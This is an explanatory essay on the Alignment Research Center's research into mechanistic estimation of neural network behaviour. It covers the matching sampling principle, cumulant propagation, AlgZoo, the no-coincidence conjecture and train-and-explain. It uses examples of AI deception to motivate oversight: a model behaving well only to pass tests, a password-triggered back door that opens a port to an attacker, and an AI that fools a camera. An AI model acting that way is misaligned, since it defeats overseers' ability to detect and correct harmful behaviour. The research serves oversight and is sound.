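- The output may depend on only the first 10 bits, and just by chance 49% of their 1,024 combinations give 1. The explanation then only needs to state which bits matter. The estimator can run the circuit on all 1,024 combinations and get the exact answer.

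The second case also shows why ARC aims only to match sampling in general. Suppose the estimator can check only 512 of the 1,024 combinations and counts the rest as half 0 and half 1. Its typical error is then about 1.1 percentage points, a modest improvement on the 2.2 points from 512 random samples. ARC hopes for much larger gains on trained networks, because they should have more structure to exploit.

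This version is flawed because π can contain the answer itself. If somebody works out the average output and writes it in π, G can copy it and easily meet the time and error conditions, even though π contains nothing about the network's structure.

ARC's repair is to ask a question that the author of the explanation couldn't have known in advance. The network now takes two inputs, a context c and the rest of the input x. Somebody fixes π first, then c is chosen at random, and G has to estimate the average output over x for that c. The error condition becomes

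E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].

For instance, c could be the first part of a message and x the rest. If c has 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ different averages, far too many for π to list. A useful π must therefore describe something that helps with most of them.

The condition limits the error only on average over random contexts, so G can still be badly wrong about a few of them. This matters for the agent that defends a computer system, because an attacker doesn't choose messages at random.

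The principle also states only that a suitable explanation exists. A variant adds that an algorithm can build the explanation while the network is being trained, with about as much compute as the training takes. Neither version requires that a person be able to read the explanation.

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) call the conjecture bold. It implies, for example, that someone could estimate how often one chess network would beat another without having them play, by reasoning about the rules and the strengths and weaknesses of different strategies.

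### A stronger conjecture that failed

Without a formal definition of "mechanistic", nobody can prove or disprove the principle, and it is hard to have AI systems search for estimators that satisfy it. ARC looked for a formal property that could replace the word.

With t samples, the squared error of sampling is proportional to 1/t. The sum of these errors over all t is a multiple of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. ARC conjectured that there is always a mechanistic estimator for which this sum, the *cumulative squared error*, is finite. Such an estimator would beat sampling by only a logarithmic factor, but a search program could test for the property without a definition of "mechanistic".

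Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that they found such estimators for several problems, including estimating the share of assignments that satisfy a random logical formula. After about six months of work, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general conjecture. Hilton and colleagues verified the counterexample in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. It refutes only a version of the conjecture that counts how often the estimator looks up a value. They consider the main version "very likely false", though disproving it may require a further assumption about which problems are hard to compute.

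They write that the counterexample does not refute the matching sampling principle and is only a small reason to doubt it. The formal property was also an imperfect substitute for judging whether an estimator is mechanistic. Quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which spread their sample inputs more evenly than random sampling does, often have a finite total without being mechanistic. Researchers therefore still have to make that judgment case by case.

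### Passing a distribution through a network

ARC's clearest success so far is on networks with random weights. Wu and colleagues study *multilayer perceptrons*, the simplest common type of neural network. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights and then applies a simple function, usually ReLU, to each result. The task is to estimate a given network's average output from its weights when the inputs are independent random numbers that follow a standard bell curve.

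Wu and colleagues pass a description of all the inputs through the network, one layer at a time, rather than running many sampled inputs through it. The description consists of *cumulants*, numbers that summarise a probability distribution. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Third- and higher-order cumulants are all 0 for a bell curve, so they measure how far a distribution departs from one.

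A tiny network with two inputs, X and Y, shows the steps:

1. At the start, X and Y each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and all the other cumulants are 0.
2. One neuron computes 0.6X + 0.8Y and another computes 0.8X − 0.6Y. Standard formulas for sums give each an average of 0 and a variance of 1, with a covariance of 0. This step is exact.
3. ReLU turns negative values into 0. For a standard bell curve this gives an average of about 0.40 and a variance of about 0.34, which we can calculate without running the network.
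4. A neuron in the next layer computes twice the first result minus the second. Its average is 0.40 and its variance is 5 × 0.34, or about 1.70.
5. That neuron also applies ReLU. If we treat its distribution as a bell curve, we estimate its average output at 0.74. The true value is about 0.65, because the numbers coming out of step 3 are lopsided. A correction for the third-order cumulant brings the estimate to 0.72.

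Dropping the higher-order cumulants is a form of the presumption of independence, since it assumes no complicated structure in how the neurons vary together. In a random network with hundreds of neurons per layer, each neuron sums hundreds of small contributions, so its distribution before ReLU is much closer to a bell curve and the corrections work far better than in this tiny example.

The algorithm tracks cumulants up to some order K, and its mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ as the width n (the number of neurons per layer) grows. To achieve this, Wu and colleagues had to calculate more carefully the terms in which a neuron is repeated. Two different neurons typically have a covariance of about 1/√n, so rough approximations add little error, but a neuron's covariance with itself, which is its variance, doesn't shrink with n. In an experiment without these refinements, the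 error stopped falling as networks got wider.

A single run of the network takes on the order of n² operations, so sampling needs n²/ε² to reach a mean squared error of about ε². The basic algorithm matches this. A faster version stores the cumulants in a compressed form and needs only n/ε², which makes it n times faster, apart from constant factors. The theorem for the faster version has several conditions:

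- The weights are independent random numbers from a bell curve with variance 2/n, and the error is an average over such networks.
- The number of layers stays fixed while the width grows.
- The function applied at each neuron is a polynomial. ReLU isn't one, although Wu and colleagues expect that the proof could cover it.
- ε² is at most on the order of 1/n², so the required accuracy is high enough that sampling would need on the order of n² runs or more. It must also shrink no faster than some fixed power of 1/n.

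### Results at width 256

The theorem gives no guarantee for a network of any particular size, so Wu and colleagues tested the algorithms on ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer. They ran each network on about 17 billion inputs to find the true averages.

With two hidden layers, the faster versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 for the same number of arithmetic operations, and with four, by a factor of around 10 to 100. With eight, the algorithms began to do worse than sampling when they tracked fourth-order cumulants. Quasi-Monte Carlo improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10.

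These comparisons count arithmetic operations. When compared by running time, the algorithms often do worse than sampling, because ARC did not seriously try to optimise the code.

The advantage was larger for rare outputs. Wu and colleagues changed the end of networks with four hidden layers so that they output 1 if a certain value exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability of exceeding 3. Their algorithm used about as many operations as 5,695 samples. Once the probability is below about 1 in 5,700, guessing 0 is better than relying on that many samples, because they will probably include no examples. The algorithm's relative error was still under 30% for probabilities 100 times lower, around 1 in 570,000. It beat every other method tested until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower.

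The algorithm can do this because it estimates the shape of the whole distribution, including parts that no sample would reach. This is why ARC hopes to use mechanistic estimates against rare catastrophic outputs.

All of these networks are *untrained*, with random weights. The problems in Hilton, Robinson and colleagues' *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026), which include counting the solutions of random logical formulas, also have no learned parameters. Neither the networks nor the problems have learned structure for an explanation to describe, so they test how good the default estimate is, but not whether an explanation can correct it.

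### A public contest on untrained networks

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the contest platform AIcrowd invited others to improve on these algorithms. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes the same task, with random weights and a fixed number of arithmetic operations. Contestants could use any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic.

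Phase 1 used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best Phase 1 methods tended to be variations of sampling. For Phase 2, which closed on 17 October 2026, the organisers chose networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep to make cumulant-based methods more competitive.

A forum post by one participant, *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE*, shows how much the shape of the network matters. It compares a simple estimator that tracks averages and covariances with sampling that used the same number of operations. The table gives the estimator's squared error as a fraction of sampling's, so lower numbers favor the estimator.

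| Layers | Width 64 | Width 256 | Width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| 12 | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.07 |

The advantage grows with width and shrinks with depth, as the theory would suggest, because each layer adds approximation errors that later layers pass on. Phase 1 shows that ARC's existing methods were not the best available for deep, narrow networks, even without the complications of training. It doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, since somebody may still find a better mechanistic method for those networks.

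### Why training makes estimates harder

Training selects weights because they work well together, so it is a bad idea to assume that they are unrelated. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that low-order cumulants are usually the important ones in a random network, but particular high-order cumulants can matter much more in a trained one. An algorithm that drops these high-order cumulants therefore discards structure that training produced.

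ARC plans to give the algorithm an explanation that indicates which high-order cumulants to track, and to update this explanation with each training step. It compares the plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, because every network begins with random weights. ARC has not yet worked out the inductive step, from one moment in training to the next, and expects it to be much harder.

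*Competing with sampling* reports substantial but incomplete work on partly trained networks with a single, very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the second set of weights. Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because the estimates become less reliable once the smaller network's weights are no longer random.

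Real inputs are another obstacle because, unlike the inputs in the experiments, they don't have a known distribution. Nobody can deduce from a model's weights, for example, how often people will ask it for help with homework. Winer thinks it is fine to learn the distribution from samples, because the world's data hasn't been shaped to fool overseers, as the model may have been during training. An estimator could then calculate mechanistically what the model does with that distribution, though ARC has spent little time on the details.

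### Three trained networks

*AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), presents a collection of very small trained networks, with 8 to 1,408 parameters, as a test for anyone who hopes to understand networks fully. ARC has spent the most time on networks that read a list of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second-largest.

The smallest that ARC analyses in detail has 10 parameters and reads two numbers, so it only has to pick the smaller one. A version that ARC built by hand shows how it works. It has two neurons, P and Q, and every weight is 1 or −1. After the first number, x₀, P holds ReLU(x₀) and Q holds ReLU(−x₀). When the second number, x₁, arrives, they change to

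P′ = ReLU(Q − P + x₁) and Q′ = ReLU(P − Q − x₁).

Since P − Q equals x₀, P′ is positive when x₁ is larger, and Q′ is positive when x₀ is larger. For the list (5, 3), P′ is 0 and Q′ is 2, so the network correctly picks the second position.

The trained network does nearly the same thing, but its weights aren't exactly 1 and −1. ARC divides the possible pairs of numbers into six regions. In each region, the network's decision depends on the sign of a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive numbers that differ from region to region. In four regions, the network is right as long as whichever of a₀ and a₁ should be larger is larger. In the other two, a₀ and a₁ have to be almost equal, and they are, to within about one part in 2,048. ARC uses this to estimate that the network is wrong on about 1 in 13,000 pairs, which is very close to the measured rate. Sampling would take tens of thousands of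 runs to be that precise.

The surprise of this explanation is about 40 bits. Checking the signs of the 10 parameters and the sizes of four of them accounts for 14 bits, comparing a₀ and a₁ in the first four regions accounts for 4, and a₀ and a₁ being nearly equal in the other two regions accounts for 22. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of selection that training applied, so it considers this network fully understood.

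A second network has 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC used approximate symmetries to avoid checking every region, and its method was roughly as efficient as sampling. An estimate for a single network could be right by luck, so ARC added random noise to the weights and averaged the error over many altered networks. ARC believes that it more or less fully understands this network, though it is less sure than it was about the first.

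The third network has 432 parameters, takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. It has far too many regions to check. ARC worked out what five of its 16 neurons do. One of them keeps track of the largest positive number so far, leaving out the most recent. Another computes the largest number, leaving out a different one, and subtracts the most recent. Using this idea, ARC built a 22-neuron network by hand that is right 99% of the time.

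Many researchers would count this as a good explanation, but it doesn't give ARC an adequate estimate of the trained network's accuracy. Most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections that are hard to interpret, and nobody has matched most of the trained neurons to neurons in the handmade network. The descriptions of the five neurons are approximate, and ARC hasn't worked out how errors in those descriptions affect the output.

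*AlgZoo* challenges other researchers to estimate this network's accuracy mechanistically and do as well as sampling. ARC would consider that a major breakthrough, even though the network's task is easy for a language model, which has millions of times as many parameters.

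## Whether every behaviour has an explanation that can be found

*AlgZoo*'s 432-parameter network may have no adequate explanation, or it may have one that is too hard to find. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026), ARC's executive director, describes the organisation's plan as two bets. One is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. The other is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon, so explaining a network would be about as hard as training it. An overseer needs both to be true, because an explanation of a harmful command is little help if nobody can find it before the model issues the command.

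### Outrageous coincidences

The belief that explanations exist comes from mathematics. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's question of why mathematicians are often confident about statements they can't prove. For example, they believe without proof that each digit makes up a tenth of the digits of π. Gowers's answer is that there is no sign of any reason for π to favour a digit, and that it would be an outrageous coincidence if π favoured one without a reason. He proposes a general *no-coincidence principle*: if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it.

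The reason doesn't have to be a proof. For example, primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than primes that leave 1. Mathematicians have a convincing informal argument for this, but the only proof that ARC mentions assumes strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

The principle also differs from ordinary induction. Suppose that 11% of the first million digits of π were 3s. Induction would lead us to expect the pattern to continue. The no-coincidence principle implies that there is a reason for the pattern, and we can't be sure whether it will continue until we know the reason. If the pattern went on forever for no reason, the inductive prediction would be right but the principle would be false.

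ARC wanted a version precise enough to be true or false, so it stated one about *reversible circuits*. A reversible circuit maps each string of bits to a string of the same length, and different inputs always give different outputs. Let C be a reversible circuit on 3n bits, and let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros.

If n is 20, about 1.1 trillion inputs end in 20 zeros. If C scrambled its inputs at random, each of these would have about a one in a million chance of giving an output that ends in 20 zeros, so we would expect about a million such outputs. The chance of getting none is

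(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ),

which for n = 20 is 1 in a number with about 455,000 digits. ARC suggests a way to build random circuits that allows a huge number of different circuits of this size, but that number has fewer than 70,000 digits. We therefore wouldn't expect even one of them to have the property by luck.

Some circuits do have it, though. One of them simply flips every bit, so an input that ends in zeros gives an output that ends in ones. ARC's conjecture is that every circuit with the property has some structure of this kind, which somebody could point out briefly. Formally, there is an algorithm V that runs in polynomial time, takes a circuit C and a piece of advice π, and meets two conditions:

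- For every C that has the property, there is some π of polynomial length that makes V accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

V can accept C without establishing that C has the property. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no visible pattern. Only 2ⁿ inputs to the scrambled part end in n zeros, so we expect about one hit, and the chance of none is about 37%. V can't determine which of these circuits have the property, so it should accept all of them when π identifies the unchanged bits. V is allowed to do this because very few random circuits leave a third of their bits unchanged.

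The 99% matters because if V had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Roughly, NP = coNP means that whenever a search has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none. Most complexity theorists think NP = coNP is false, and so does ARC.

The choice of property matters too. ARC first considered circuits that output 1 for every input, but V could check this property by running a few random inputs, without any explanation. A version about graphs with unusually many triangles was true, but for a reason ARC found relatively uninteresting. With reversible circuits, only about one input in 2ⁿ would show that the property fails, so sampling quickly becomes impractical as n grows.

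### Reasons to doubt that explanations always exist

In the comments under *A computational no-coincidence principle*, ARC acknowledges that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. The direct evidence for it is slight. Neyman, who wrote the post, reports that the small circuits ARC generated with the property had very obvious structure. He bases his belief about large circuits mostly on Gowers's intuition. ARC also suspects that, if the conjecture is true, the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor refute it, because nobody could completely rule out a circuit that has the property by luck.

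One commenter objected that most true statements have no shorter explanation than "we checked". For instance, a simple program might stop after exactly 100 steps, and there may be no further reason why. Hilton replied that the principle allows for this. Ten bits can specify about 1,000 programs, and if each has a 1% chance of doing something odd, about ten will do it, and we need no reason for any of them. We should look for a reason only when a coincidence is too unlikely given the number of places where it could have happened. The reversible-circuit property easily meets that standard.

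The commenter wasn't persuaded and argued that any formal system of heuristic arguments will have blind spots, just as any system of proofs does. On this view, mathematicians usually find reasons because they choose to study questions that have them. Hilton's reply answers the 100-step example but not this argument, which implies that some extremely surprising facts have no short explanation.

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, gave a possible example in 2025. The Hadamard conjecture states that for every multiple of four, there is a square grid of that size, filled with 1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected this to be true, but ARC couldn't find a simple argument for it. Matolcsi wrote that ARC was more or less committed to the view that the conjecture either is false or has a simple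 explanation that everyone has missed.

*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, under a plausible extra assumption, a slightly weakened form of the conjecture implies much stronger forms. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) replaces the circuits with neural networks to bring the conjecture closer to AI.

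They first needed networks whose outputs on different inputs are nearly unrelated, as they are for random reversible circuits. Take a very wide network with random weights, and let σ be the function that it applies at each neuron. If two inputs have correlation k in one layer, their correlation in the next is about

E[σ(z₁)σ(z₂)] / E[σ(z)²],

where z₁ and z₂ follow standard bell curves with correlation k. For ReLU, two inputs with correlation 0 in one layer have a correlation of about 0.32 in the next, and it keeps rising toward 1. In a deep ReLU network, all inputs therefore end up looking alike. Dunbar and Aaronson prove that the correlation dies away exactly when σ is nonlinear and has an average of 0 over a standard bell curve. The common function tanh meets this condition, and so does ReLU if we subtract about 0.40 from it.

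Their version of the conjecture uses tanh networks with n inputs, each 1 or −1, and n outputs. The surprising property is that no input makes every output negative. As stated, this seems to need a repair. In a random network, each of the 2ⁿ inputs has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of making every output negative, so we should expect about one such input. If the outputs are nearly independent across inputs, roughly 37% of random networks will have none. V would then have to accept far more than 1% of random networks, and the conjecture would fail for a reason unrelated to explanations. The property would be rare if it covered only half of the outputs.

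Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether their conjecture is true. They also acknowledge that they proved a weaker kind of independence than others have proved for reversible circuits. They think that if the conjecture is false, that would be evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common and that we should expect them inside AI models. This goes further than the definition supports, since a single exception at each size would make the conjecture false, and training might never produce those exceptions.

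### How hard it is to find a small circuit

Even if every behaviour has an explanation, finding it could take too long to be practical. The most systematic results on this problem are about circuits in the earlier sense, meaning parts of a neural network. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how quickly an algorithm could answer various questions about the neurons in multilayer perceptrons.

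| What to find | For given inputs | For every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| At most u neurons that reproduce the output by themselves | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| At most u neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| At most u neurons that overlap every circuit that reproduces the output | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| A circuit that reproduces the output, and one neuron it can't do without | Polynomial time | Unknown |

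If a problem is NP-complete or NP-hard, no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. A network with 100 neurons has about 10³⁰ possible circuits, and the result implies that no fast method of searching them always works. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are thought to be even harder. One run is enough to check a small circuit proposed for a single input, but checking a circuit that must work for every input is itself hard.

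The usual ways around such a result mostly fail here. The problem remains hard even for shallow networks. Under standard assumptions, no efficient method always finds a circuit within some fixed number of neurons of the smallest, and none gives the right answer with high probability.

The problem in the last row of the table can be solved easily by removing neurons one at a time until none are left. The full network reproduces the output and the empty one doesn't, so one of the removals must break the behaviour. The circuit just before that removal is the answer, but it may contain many unnecessary neurons. Adolfi and colleagues think this explains the mixed record of existing methods, which often remove one component at a time. These methods are fast and find circuits that work on the test inputs, but the circuits may be larger than necessary and may fail on other inputs.

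These hardness results are about the worst case. Researchers usually prove them by showing how to build networks that encode difficult puzzles, so that finding the small circuit would also solve the puzzle. Training may rarely produce such networks. People also solve many large NP-complete problems in practice, because the cases they meet have helpful structure. Adolfi and colleagues show that several of the questions about given inputs can be translated into logic puzzles, for which good solvers exist. Hadad and colleagues found that a search with formal guarantees also worked on small image networks.

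Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could be easier than the worst case, for example if they contain many circuits that do the same job, but they believe the evidence so far is against this. Their results show that a general method has to use some fact about trained networks that doesn't hold for all networks, and nobody has established such a fact.

The results apply less directly to ARC's plan. The problems in the table are hard because the solution must use few neurons. Without that limit, the whole network would be a solution, since it reproduces its own output. ARC would accept an explanation that is as long as the list of weights, and the explanation doesn't have to be a circuit.

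### Programs that nobody can read

Cryptography poses a more direct problem for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Winer explains in ARC's 2026 overview that most cryptographers believe a form of *obfuscation* is possible. Roughly, someone could rewrite a program so that it behaves exactly as before, but no one with a realistic amount of computing power could learn more about how it works from the new code than from running it. The same would apply to a neural network, which is also a program.

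If that is right, one of ARC's two bets can be true while the other is false. An obfuscated program has an explanation, consisting of the original program and a record of how somebody rewrote it. Whoever rewrote it could provide this explanation at once, but nobody else could recover it from the finished code in a reasonable time by any method of analysis.

This too is a worst case, because ordinary training isn't designed to obfuscate anything. But it rules out a method guaranteed to explain every finished network, however it was produced. An overseer who receives only the weights can't assume that more careful analysis would eventually reveal what the network does.

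### Building the explanation during training

ARC's answer is to follow training step by step and see each piece of structure as the network acquires it. Someone who does this is in the same position as the person who rewrote the obfuscated program. Wu and colleagues' conjecture about mechanistic estimates likewise assumes access to the training trajectory, or to whatever other process selected the weights.

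The Alignment Research Center calls the formal version "train and explain". It extends the matching sampling principle, the conjecture that mechanistic estimates can do at least as well as sampling when given a suitable explanation. A training algorithm T takes a random seed s and produces the trained network's weights, T(s). The seed fixes the starting weights and the random choice of examples. An explaining algorithm E takes the same seed and produces an explanation, E(s). Because E has the seed, it can follow everything that happens in training.

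The conjecture is that for every type of network M there is a mechanistic estimator G, and for every T an explaining algorithm E that takes at most a constant multiple of T's time, such that for every tolerance ε, G keeps to the same time limit as before and

E_{c,s}[(G(T(s), E(s), c, ε) − E_x[M_{T(s)}(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_{c,s}[Var_x[M_{T(s)}(c, x)]].

As before, c is a random context and x is the rest of the input. E with a subscript is an average, and E(s) is the explanation. The error condition now averages over training runs as well as contexts, so G may also do badly on an occasional training run.

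If explaining a model takes exactly as long as training it, the total time doubles. ARC considers this a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe. But the formal statement allows explaining to take any constant multiple of the training time, which could be ten or a hundred, and a developer racing competitors might not accept that.

G also has no way to check the explanation. Suppose T tries many sets of weights and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by luck. E can report this because it has access to the selection process, but there may be no short argument that would convince someone who hadn't seen the selection. ARC thinks that verifying every explanation would multiply the time G needs by the length of the weights, which is at least a billion for a network with a billion weights. G therefore has to rely on E being correct, and an overseer who relies on G has to be sure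 that somebody ran E honestly on the real training process. An explanation supplied afterwards would not have this guarantee.

This requirement could cause practical trouble because companies often continue training a model they already have. Matolcsi asked what ARC would do if a company had built its base model in 2024, before any explaining algorithm existed. He thought ARC's position was that this could make the plan fail, and that ARC might have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch.

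It also isn't clear what E should write down. Winer's best guess is that the explanation should be some kind of compression. He gives the example of AlphaZero, a system that learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of the games, the training algorithm and a random seed determine AlphaZero completely, so a very short program describes it. But that program takes as long to run as the original training, so it is too slow for quick estimates. Winer suggests a series of programs, each longer and faster than the one before. He calls these thoughts half-baked, and says that ARC doesn't fully understand even one non-trivial problem of this type.

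### Facts that need no explanation

Matolcsi's central objection is that some behaviour has no explanation inside the network. GPT-2 continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of American history, and no account of the network could include all of that. Anyone explaining the behaviour therefore has to accept the pairing as a brute fact about the training text. But they could also accept "the model behaves well whenever it is prompted to" as a brute fact, because it was true in every test. That would be useless to an overseer, since the model might be behaving well only to pass the tests.

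At the time, ARC didn't plan to draw a sharp line between these cases. It hoped to define a score for explanations and have an automated search improve the score within a limited budget. The search would explain the most important things first. Matolcsi thought nobody knew how to define such a score. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both. If the score rewards deep explanations, the search might use its whole budget rediscovering Newton's theory, which plays no part in the model's computation, but if it doesn't, the search might stop before it explains why a model behaves well.

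He saw the same problem in explanations that refer to goals. We can expect food in a shop without knowing the details, because the staff are competent and it's their job to stock the shelves. But if we say that the AI system guarding a diamond is competent and aims to make the camera show the diamond, that explains a picture stuck in front of the lens as well as it explains honest protection.

Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC's position had changed. ARC used to treat some facts about computations as brute facts, such as the rule of thumb that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. He now thinks ARC has to explain everything in a purely computational system. For example, given a chess program and a particular opponent, a mechanistic estimate should predict how much the program's chance of winning falls if it loses its queen, and do so more accurately than playing a number of games would.

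On this view, brute facts arise only when data come from an unknown source, such as people's writing. An explanation can include facts learned from examples, as Winer also proposed, but it has to explain the network mechanistically. Simple facts are also preferable to complicated ones. That "Obama" follows "Barack" is a simple fact that takes up a tiny share of the model's weights. "This model always behaves well when asked" is about as complicated as the model itself, because stating it precisely means specifying the model. Christiano grants that the world could happen to produce only inputs on which the model behaves well, but no sensible learning method would adopt such a complicated hypothesis.

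He also thinks that ARC no longer needs a score that ranks what to explain. A single explanation, roughly as long as the network's weights, would describe the structure that training put in the whole network. It would leave out unimportant details, which the estimator would handle by spending more computing time on a question. A very specific question might need extra advice, about as long as the question.

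This reply settles the original puzzle in principle. The pairing of two names is a fact about the text people write, and the network computes its good behaviour from such facts, so there is more reason to accept the pairing without explanation than the behaviour. The reply also makes it easier to tell whether ARC is failing. The inputs in *AlgZoo* have a known distribution, so ARC can't excuse a poor estimate there by calling the network's accuracy a brute fact.

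But the same hard choice arises when an explanation has to include facts about the world. Christiano concedes someone must still decide which facts about the data to model. He wants these to be roughly the facts the AI system has learned, and expects to find them by training on a similar objective. Nobody has tested this, and he would rather wait until ARC can explain networks in purely computational settings. He thinks the rest could then be tested fairly quickly. But any realistic model learns from human data, so the whole plan depends on the part he has postponed. The line between data and computation is also less clear when a model trains on the results of its own actions, because the data then depend partly on the model.

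The reply also doesn't fully answer the point about goals. Christiano accepts that an AI system that builds another may not know whether the new system is safe, and that an explanation of the first system wouldn't settle it. He regards this as a new alignment problem, which the first system would have to solve with whatever techniques it has.

### Christiano's odds

*Returning to ARC* gives rough probabilities. Christiano thinks it very likely that computational phenomena have explanations, but puts the chance that finding them is affordable at less than 50%. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems that are broadly better than people make its work obsolete. He defines these goals as follows:

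- ARC can explain the behaviour of trained models automatically and efficiently.
- The methods also work for models trained on real-world data, and separate what an explanation learns about the world from what it works out about the model.
- The explanations give accurate estimates, including answers to questions that sampling could never settle.

Christiano's optimism rests on the history of mathematics and physics. When a simulation or calculation has surprised people, in essentially every case they have eventually understood it well enough to predict roughly the same result by analysis. Mathematicians found and explained thousands of phenomena by hand. Gradient descent now finds much more complicated ones, and he hopes it can find their explanations too.

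The record is less reassuring about how much work it takes to find an explanation than about whether one exists. Mathematicians could leave a question alone if it looked hopeless, whereas an overseer has to deal with whatever training produces. Proofs and explanations have also sometimes come long after the discovery, but ARC needs its explanation by the end of the training run. Christiano himself points out that nobody can predict how often GPT-5.6 will solve simple, randomly generated maths problems without running it.

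He thinks the work is worthwhile even if its odds of success are low. He estimates a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and considers ARC's approach the most promising backup. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years might lower the risk of an AI takeover from 20% to 19.6%. Matolcsi reported that his former colleagues usually gave the ambitious plans a 10–20% chance of success, but he put the chance at about zero. Christiano thinks that if the plan is going to fail, there is a significant chance that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.

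## Whether a person has to understand the explanation

Suppose ARC's plan works, and developers have a complete explanation of a model when they finish training it. The explanation may be as long as the model's weights, and it may be impossible for a person to read. ARC thinks such an explanation is good enough, as long as an algorithm can use it to answer questions about the model. On another view, oversight has failed in this case, because an overseer needs an account that a person can follow.

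### An account that a person can follow

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare a model that only makes predictions to an oracle. We might believe an oracle because it has usually been right, but we can't see why a particular answer should be right. They argue that a neural network offers more, because the computation behind an output is itself an implicit explanation of it. If researchers can extract that explanation, an overseer can judge a command by the reasoning behind it, without relying on the model's track record.

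They call an explanation *explanatorily faithful* to the extent that it matches the network's internal steps. Write xᵢ for the network's activations at layer i, and sᵢ for the activations that the explanation implies. For the inputs in question, sᵢ must be close to xᵢ at every layer. Reproducing the network's outputs isn't enough. They also set four conditions:

- The explanation is *model-level*, meaning that it concerns the network itself and not the larger software system around it.
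- It is *ontic*, meaning that it refers to things that really exist in the network and not to convenient fictions that help with prediction.
- It is *causal-mechanistic*, so it follows the process from input to output without gaps.
- It is *falsifiable*, so evidence could show that it is wrong.

The first condition limits overseers, because a company might build its security agent from several models with tools and a shared memory, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that explaining each model may not explain what the models do together. They also argue that a network has a single ideal explanation, which is hard to reconcile with the thousands of perfect explanations that Méloux and colleagues found for one tiny XOR network.

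Human understanding also depends on which concepts the network uses. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept *alien* if the model's computation depends on it but nobody can effectively translate it into human terms. They conjecture that such concepts are few or absent, and call this the *Principle of Explanatory Optimism*. The strong form is that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an AI system whose workings contain explanations of this kind, and the weak form is that they can understand most of it. Both forms apply only to systems within some class of complexity, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave for others to define. They argue that interpretability research can't succeed without some version of the principle, but offer no arguments that it is true.

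Even if the principle is true, it may not meet an overseer's needs. The strong form allows people enough time, memory aids and other tools, but an overseer may have to approve a command within minutes. The weak form allows part of the model's behaviour to be incomprehensible, and a back door could be in that part.

### An explanation that only an algorithm reads

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) expects networks to contain mathematical structures far too complex for people to understand fully. It therefore wants explanations to be written in a formal language and given to an algorithm as input. ARC says that nearly all other interpretability research aims for a partial, human understanding, while its own goal is "full, algorithmic understanding".

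The other premise is that an overseer mainly needs answers. Someone who knows how likely the security agent is to open a port to an attacker can act on that probability without following its derivation. But a person who relies on ARC's approach still has to trust the algorithm, the question someone gave it, and how that question defines the property.

The algorithm may be the easiest part to trust, because one estimator would serve every network of the same type and experts could study it once instead of studying each new model. But the estimator would have to use its explanation without verifying it, and its estimates would be accurate only on average.

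Next, someone has to choose the right question. Suppose the agent opens a port whenever a message contains a certain password. The estimator could correctly estimate that this almost never happens on ordinary traffic, because ordinary traffic doesn't contain the password. The overseer would have to ask about messages from someone who knows the password.

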